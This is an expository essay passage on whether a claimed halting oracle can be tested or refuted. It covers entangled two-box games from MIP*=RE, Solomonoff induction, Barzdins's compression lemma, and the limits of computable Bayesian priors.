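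However, the tester can't be sure of having such a helpful oracle. If a method of refutation works with every arbitration oracle, the tester can carry it out without one. As in Taylor's 2024 proof, the tester branches over the possible answers, and rejects the box once all the remaining branches reject it. Taylor's conclusion is therefore correct for methods that are guaranteed to work, although a tester who happens to have the right oracle may do better.

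### Which axioms the tester may use

Another commenter asked why consistency with PA should be the standard, since simplicity might be a reason to adopt a stronger theory. The choice of axioms hardly matters for arbitration oracles, because we only need to run a machine to expose a mistake. But it does affect which imitations of stronger oracles a tester can catch.

A tester who relies on set theory can catch a false "halts" for Z, but not for set theory's own counterpart to Z. Every formal system of this kind has such a machine, as Aaronson explains in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*. Yedidia and Aaronson wrote one out for set theory, and it runs forever if a stronger theory called SRP is consistent, according to *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. A tester who accepts that SRP is consistent could catch a false "halts" for that machine, but would need another assumption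 for SRP's own machine.

No choice of axioms raises the limit, as long as a program can list them. A program can then also list the sets of answers that the axioms refute, so the argument about Π⁰₁ classes still applies. Stronger axioms are also riskier, because if they are false, the tester may reject a genuine oracle.

### Two boxes that cannot communicate

The ceiling also assumes that the tester has only one box to test and wants any refutation to be certain. Without those assumptions, the tester may be able to expose a false "halts" even though every message is short.

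Ji, Natarajan and colleagues proved the relevant theorem in *MIP\* = RE* (2020) and have since formalised its main statement in the proof checker Lean. It concerns a tester with limited computing time who questions two boxes with unlimited computing power. The boxes may plan together beforehand and share entangled quantum particles, which allow correlations between their answers that planning alone couldn't produce. But they can't communicate once the questioning starts.

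A simpler test shows why it helps to question the boxes separately. Suppose two boxes without entanglement are used to test the claim that the points of a network can be divided into two sides so that at least 90% of the links run between the sides. The tester picks a link at random and sends each box one of the link's two end points, also chosen at random. Each box replies with a side. The replies should match if both boxes received the same point and differ if they received different points. Neither box has access to the point the other received, so they can't coordinate their replies based on both points. If they nearly always pass, they must be using a division in which most links run between the two sides.

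Ji and colleagues turn any machine M into a game of this general kind. Two entangled boxes can win every time if M halts, but with probability at most 1/2 if it never halts. *Halting Is Poly-Time Quantum Provable* (2020) points out that the tester's time is polynomial in the length of the input "regardless of how long" M takes to halt.

The construction uses a series of games. In game n, the tester runs M for n steps and accepts at once if M halts. Otherwise, the tester plays a compressed version of game 2<sup>n</sup>. Compression greatly reduces the tester's running time, and if the boxes can always win the original game, they can always win the compressed one. If M halts after T steps, the boxes automatically win every game from T onwards. They can also always win the earlier games, because each leads to a compressed version of a later game that they can always win. If M never halts, each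 game leads to a larger one without end, and no finite amount of entanglement lets the boxes win any of them with probability above 1/2.

The theorem of Ji and colleagues suggests a way to falsify a halting oracle, though they do not discuss this use. Suppose someone claims that two boxes can jointly solve the halting problem and win the game for every machine they report as halting. The tester can refute a false report of "never halts" by running the machine until it halts. After a report of "halts", the tester plays the game repeatedly. A genuine pair never loses, so a single loss refutes the claim. If the machine never halts, the pair's chance of winning k rounds in a row is at most 1 in 2<sup>k</sup>. Boxes that falsely reported that Z halts would have less than one chance in a million of winning twenty rounds in a row.

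Taylor's first oracle had to state a halting time, a number that could be too long for anyone to read. Here the tester never sees that number, but the entanglement the boxes need grows with it, faster than any computable function of the machine's length. Aaronson, in *MIP\*=RE*, describes the boxes as quantum computers of unlimited power that the tester doesn't trust.

The tester still has to trust some physics. The boxes must be unable to exchange signals during a round, or they could adjust their answers to each other. The theorem also assumes the usual model of entanglement, the tensor-product model, in which each box measures its own separate part of a shared quantum system. In the more general commuting-operator model, both boxes may measure the same system, as long as the order of their measurements makes no difference. Ji and colleagues use a machine that never halts to construct a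 game that boxes of this more general kind could win every time. If such boxes were physically possible, they could falsely report that the machine halts and never be caught. Tobias Fritz, in a comment on Aaronson's post, argues from quantum field theory that all physically possible correlations between separated boxes probably fit the tensor-product model. An experiment could in principle help to decide between the models, but Lin (2025), in *MIP<sup>co</sup> = coRE*, notes that the known game's question and answer sets have a size of about 10<sup>20</sup>, which makes the experiment impractical.

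Lin also proves a counterpart for machines that don't halt. In the commuting-operator model, each machine M has a game that two boxes can win every time if M never halts, but with probability below 1/2 if M halts. By winning Z's game many times in a row, two boxes could give a tester strong evidence that Z never halts, and therefore that PA is consistent. Such a streak would be evidence in the tensor-product model too, because every strategy allowed in that model is also allowed in the commuting-operator model. But for some machines that never halt, it must be impossible for any pair of boxes in the tensor-product model to win Lin's game more than half the time. Otherwise, a program could recognise every machine that never halts by searching for a strategy that wins more than half the time.

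## Solomonoff induction, computable priors and evidence by degrees

Answers that cannot prove a claim false may still make it more or less probable. In 2011 a participant in an online discussion complained that some ways of assigning probabilities give hypercomputation no chance of being real. They imagined physicists calculating a constant of nature to many binary digits and finding that, in every case anyone can check, the nth digit is 1 if the nth Turing machine halts and 0 if it doesn't. A commenter on the post imagined a device that anyone could build from liquid nitrogen, a laser and a kumquat, and that correctly answered every halting question people tried. The commenter asked whether a sceptic would go on inventing ever more complicated computable explanations forever.

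One person would, because they found it about as plausible that we live in a simulation whose operators enjoy tricks. Another thought a secret line to a computable halt-finding machine was much more plausible than anything non-computable, since nobody has any idea how a non-computable device could work. A commenter also asked how long a sceptic could keep proposing computable halting testers if, each time, someone worked out a machine that the tester got wrong and the device got right.

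The sceptics could also propose a computable device that reports "halts" only for machines that stop within K steps, for some huge number K. But K has to grow as the tests get harder, and the original poster thought that "halts within K steps" was a more complicated hypothesis than "halts". Whether it is much more complicated depends on how many bits we need to specify a large enough K.

The sceptics' position has a well-known formal version, Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Its hypotheses are programs that print sequences of bits. A program L bits long has a weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). A program is eliminated when it prints a bit that differs from the data, and the probability of the next bit depends on the total weight of the remaining programs that print it. The data could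 be a box's answers to a numbered list of halting questions. No program prints the correct answer to every halting question, so "this box is a halting oracle" is not among the hypotheses.

### Computable hypotheses about the box

In the 2018 discussion where Kosoy described counterfeit oracles, another participant imagined shops on every corner selling apparently infallible halting boxes, and asked whether we would then want to build an AI whose prior covers hypercomputable worlds, or whether Solomonoff induction would be enough. Kosoy would want the AI to use the boxes, but thought it needed only computable hypotheses about how their output relates to its sensor data.

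These hypotheses can be incomplete. "All the even-numbered bits are 1" is easy to check but leaves the odd-numbered bits unspecified. Similarly, an AI could adopt the hypothesis that if the box reports that a machine never halts, the machine will never halt. The AI couldn't compute the box's answers itself, but it could read them and predict that such a machine will still be running tomorrow. Kosoy expected the right theory of induction to allow such hypotheses, and thought it was probably not literal Solomonoff induction.

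The participant asked whether this standard would also rule out ordinary computers that are too powerful for a human mind to check. Kosoy agreed that in a sense it would, although we might accept very slow checks. Faster checks exist for some hard problems if the tester can question two machines that cannot communicate, or can reliably delete a machine's memory. It isn't clear how certain anyone could be that these conditions hold.

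Kosoy's answer seems right as far as prediction goes. Every observation happens by some date, and a report of "halts" without a number of steps implies nothing about what will have happened by that date. So a false "halts" for machine Z need not mislead the AI about anything it will observe on a given day.

### Twenty bits for a million answers

Suppose we ask a genuine oracle whether each of the first N machines on a list halts. A program can give the same N answers if it contains the number of these machines that halt. It runs all N machines in parallel until that many have stopped. The rest will never stop, so the program can print every answer. The number lies between 0 and N, so it takes about log₂ N bits to write down. For a million machines that is 20 bits, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. The rest of the program takes the same number of bits, c, however large N is.

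The time at which the last of the halting machines stops is a large enough K. This number is enormous, but we can also specify it with about 20 bits plus c.

J. Barzdins proved the general fact in 1968. According to *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008), his lemma covers every set whose members a program can list, such as the set of machines that halt. Given n, we can describe the first n yes/no answers about membership in at most log₂ n bits plus a constant, and for some of these sets no description is shorter than log₂ n. According to *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets*, the description may need up to about 2 log₂ n bits if n is not given. That doubling matters little for prediction because a program may go on printing after the nth answer, so we can round n up to a power of two and specify only the exponent,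 which takes a few more bits.

To measure how well Solomonoff induction predicts a genuine oracle, we can penalize a predictor by −log₂ p bits when it gave probability p to the answer that appears. The penalty is one bit for a 50% forecast and almost zero for a confident, correct one. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction* that a weighted mixture's total penalty exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log₂ w, where w is that predictor's initial weight. This is because the mixture's probability for the data is a sum that includes w times the predictor's probability. The bound holds for every sequence, computable or not.

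The following conclusions combine this bound with Barzdins's lemma and are not published theorems. The program that contains the count has a weight of about 2<sup>−(c+20)</sup> and makes no mistakes on the first million questions. Solomonoff induction's total penalty on those questions is therefore at most about c + 20 bits, compared with a million bits for giving each answer a probability of one half. The penalty grows by at least one bit whenever Solomonoff induction gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most about c + 20 times. Doubling the number of questions adds only about one bit to the bound.

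Yet Solomonoff induction gives probability zero to the box being right forever. Any program that keeps printing answers is wrong about some machine, so each one is eventually ruled out and replaced by a program with a larger count. After any number of correct answers, Solomonoff induction still implies that an error will come eventually, but it gives a low probability to an error on most of the next questions.

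These forecasts can still lead to bad bets. Wei Dai described a betting game in which the bit is 1 in every round except those numbered by a series of Busy Beaver values, and a correct bet on 0 pays a great deal. After several of these values, Solomonoff induction gives too much probability to a 0 in rounds whose numbers have a short description in terms of the last value, such as twice that value. An agent that follows these forecasts repeatedly wastes bets on such rounds, and doesn't bet when the next Busy Beaver round arrives, because that round's number has no short computable description. A person who had guessed the rule would avoid the wasted bets, even without being able to compute any new values.

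### A prior that includes oracles

Suppose we change the prior to give a small fixed weight to "this box is a halting oracle". If the box is genuine, no answer reduces this weight, while the total weight of the computable fakes that survive N questions shrinks roughly as 1/N. The odds in favour of the oracle therefore grow roughly in proportion to N. For some lists of questions, the lower bound in Barzdins's lemma implies that the odds grow at least that fast.

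A million correct answers raise the odds of an oracle over a box that guesses at random by a factor of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, but raise its odds over the computable fakes by a factor of only about a million. If the oracle hypothesis started out a billion times less probable than the fakes, the fakes would still be about a thousand times more probable after a million questions.

The growth is this slow only because Solomonoff's weights ignore running time. The program with the count must run until the slowest of the halting machines stops, and no computable function of N limits how long that takes. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility* describes a listable set for which, under any computable time limit, the description length must grow in proportion to the number of answers. An examiner can turn this set into halting questions by asking, for each n, whether a program that lists the set will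 ever print n. A fake that has to answer within the time limit then needs a number of bits proportional to N, so its weight shrinks exponentially. A sceptic who accepts some computable limit on the speed of hidden machinery should therefore be convinced much sooner than one who doesn't.

All these odds are for an ideal reasoner who can determine what a true oracle would answer. When the box prints "halts" for Z, that answer refutes the oracle hypothesis only if Z never halts, and a human observer may not know whether Z halts. A human can therefore update in this way only on questions with known answers.

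### Imitations that use an oracle

A prior that includes halting oracles would presumably also include weaker oracles and the programs that use them. By Taylor's ceiling argument, a machine with an arbitration oracle can imitate a halting oracle so well that it cannot be exposed using PA. A commenter on the post containing that argument, *On the falsifiability of hypercomputation part 2*, suggested that simplicity might still favour the genuine oracle, which could allow a weaker, probabilistic kind of falsification. A respondent agreed that in "hyper-Solomonoff induction" the genuine oracle would probably be more likely than the imitation, "but only by a constant factor". The respondent called this a shift in Bayesian evidence and preferred to distinguish it from both Popper's falsification and statistical significance testing, which in principle require an unlimited number of bits of evidence.

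The factor is constant as long as both hypotheses give the same probability to every answer observed. If describing the imitation takes d more bits, the odds then stay at 2<sup>d</sup> to 1. With d = 100, the factor is about 10<sup>30</sup>.

The two hypotheses must eventually predict different answers if the arbitration oracle is too weak to compute the halting function. The imitation's errors are all false reports of halting, like "halts" for Z, and there must be infinitely many of them, because otherwise a finite list of corrections would turn the imitation into a halting oracle. The first of these errors would allow an ideal reasoner to reject one hypothesis or the other, but an observer who relies on PA could not recognise it.

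The factor also grows if the arbitrary choices are random under the imitation hypothesis. Suppose the imitation is equally likely to give either answer whenever PA leaves open whether a machine halts. If we ask about k such machines, where the answer for one doesn't settle the answer for any other, a genuine oracle answers "never halts" every time, but the imitation does so with probability 1 in 2<sup>k</sup>. Twenty of these answers shift the odds toward a genuine oracle by a factor of about a million, although no single answer refutes the imitation. The commenter's probabilistic falsification is therefore possible in this case, at least for a reasoner confident that the machines run forever.

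### Priors that a computer can calculate

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction on a computer. As Sterkenburg explains, a program can produce approximations that converge to the right probability, but it can't compute how close they are. If we use a computable rule to decide when to stop, we get a computable predictor, and no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

The proof is a version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor P, a program can run P and generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which P gives a probability of at most one half. P never learns this sequence.

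We can apply the same trick to a halting box. For question n, we ask about a machine that computes the probability P assigns to the answer "halts" for that same machine, given the box's earlier answers. The machine loops forever if the probability is at least one half, and halts otherwise. A genuine oracle's answer therefore always has probability at most one half under P. P's penalty is at least one bit per question, or at least a million bits over a million questions.

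But answering these questions doesn't require an oracle. Each machine's behaviour follows from a forecast that P can calculate, so a program can run P and print the opposite of that forecast. A second predictor with this program among its hypotheses would soon get the answers right. The examiner could defeat the second predictor with new machines, but a third could learn to predict those too.

This weakens the argument from repeated rounds in the 2011 discussion. If a fixed program generates the sceptic's halting testers and each tester always gives an answer, then the right answers about the machines built to defeat them are all computable. Winning every round shows that the device matches none of the proposed testers, but some other program could have won every round too.

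Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* shows what a Bayesian with a computable prior can and cannot learn. For a given family of computable sequences, a computable prior can make the probability of the correct next bit approach 1 on every sequence only if a single program can generate a list of sequences that includes the whole family. No program can list all computable sequences, because we could use the list to build a computable sequence that is missing from it.

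Computable Bayesians can learn more if we ask only that they eventually consider each correct bit more likely than not. Belot's example is the "self-describing" sequences, which begin with k zeros and then a 1, where k is the number of a machine that computes the whole sequence. A program can learn these by counting the zeros and running machine k, though on other data it may wait forever for an output. The Bayesian version starts each forecast at one half and, if the machine produces a bit, shifts the forecast slightly toward that bit. The longer the machine takes, the smaller the shift. On self-describing sequences, the forecast therefore ends up favoring the correct bit every time, but sometimes only by a tiny margin.

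Belot also proves that a computable prior that can learn all the self-describing sequences must give some probability to the data being non-computable, even if the agent knows the data are computable. This doesn't help the case for a halting oracle, because a computable prior gives probability zero to every individual non-computable sequence, including the correct list of halting answers.

Two people with different computable priors may also never come to agree about a box. When critics call the Solomonoff prior arbitrary, its defenders argue that different versions of it converge as data accumulate. Neth argues that this reply doesn't work for the computable approximations we can actually use, because they don't always converge.

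### Refutable claims that Bayesians cannot settle

Kelly and Schulte show that Bayesian updating can do worse than a simple test. In their terms, a method gradually decides a hypothesis if its credence approaches 1 when the hypothesis is true and 0 when it is false. They describe a refutable hypothesis whose predictions are not definable in arithmetic. No Bayesian whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic can gradually decide it, and this includes many Bayesians who are not computable.

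A Bayesian has to give a hypothesis probability zero as soon as the data contradict it, which makes a halting oracle difficult to test. In one version of Taylor's first oracle, the box must state the exact number of steps a machine takes to halt. If the box prints "never halts" for a machine that will stop after a trillion steps, an ordinary tester can run the machine and wait, but a Bayesian has to reject the hypothesis that the box is an oracle immediately, which requires already knowing that the machine halts.

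Kelly and Schulte prove that if a Bayesian always does this, and its credence in the hypothesis doesn't settle at zero when the hypothesis is true, then it could be used to compute the hypothesis's predictions. The exact-step oracle is not computable, so no computable Bayesian can gradually decide whether a box is one.

Kelly and Schulte add in a note that every Bayesian gradually decides every hypothesis of this kind with probability 1, as measured by the Bayesian's own prior. All the failures lie in a set of data sequences to which that prior gives probability zero. They leave readers to decide whether to require success on every sequence or only with probability 1, and point out that a computer can succeed on every sequence in their example.

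Success with probability 1 is too weak a standard for testing a halting oracle. A computable prior gives probability zero to the genuine oracle's answers, so a Bayesian who starts with no credence in the oracle and never changes it meets this standard. This Bayesian fails only on the sequence that a genuine oracle would produce.
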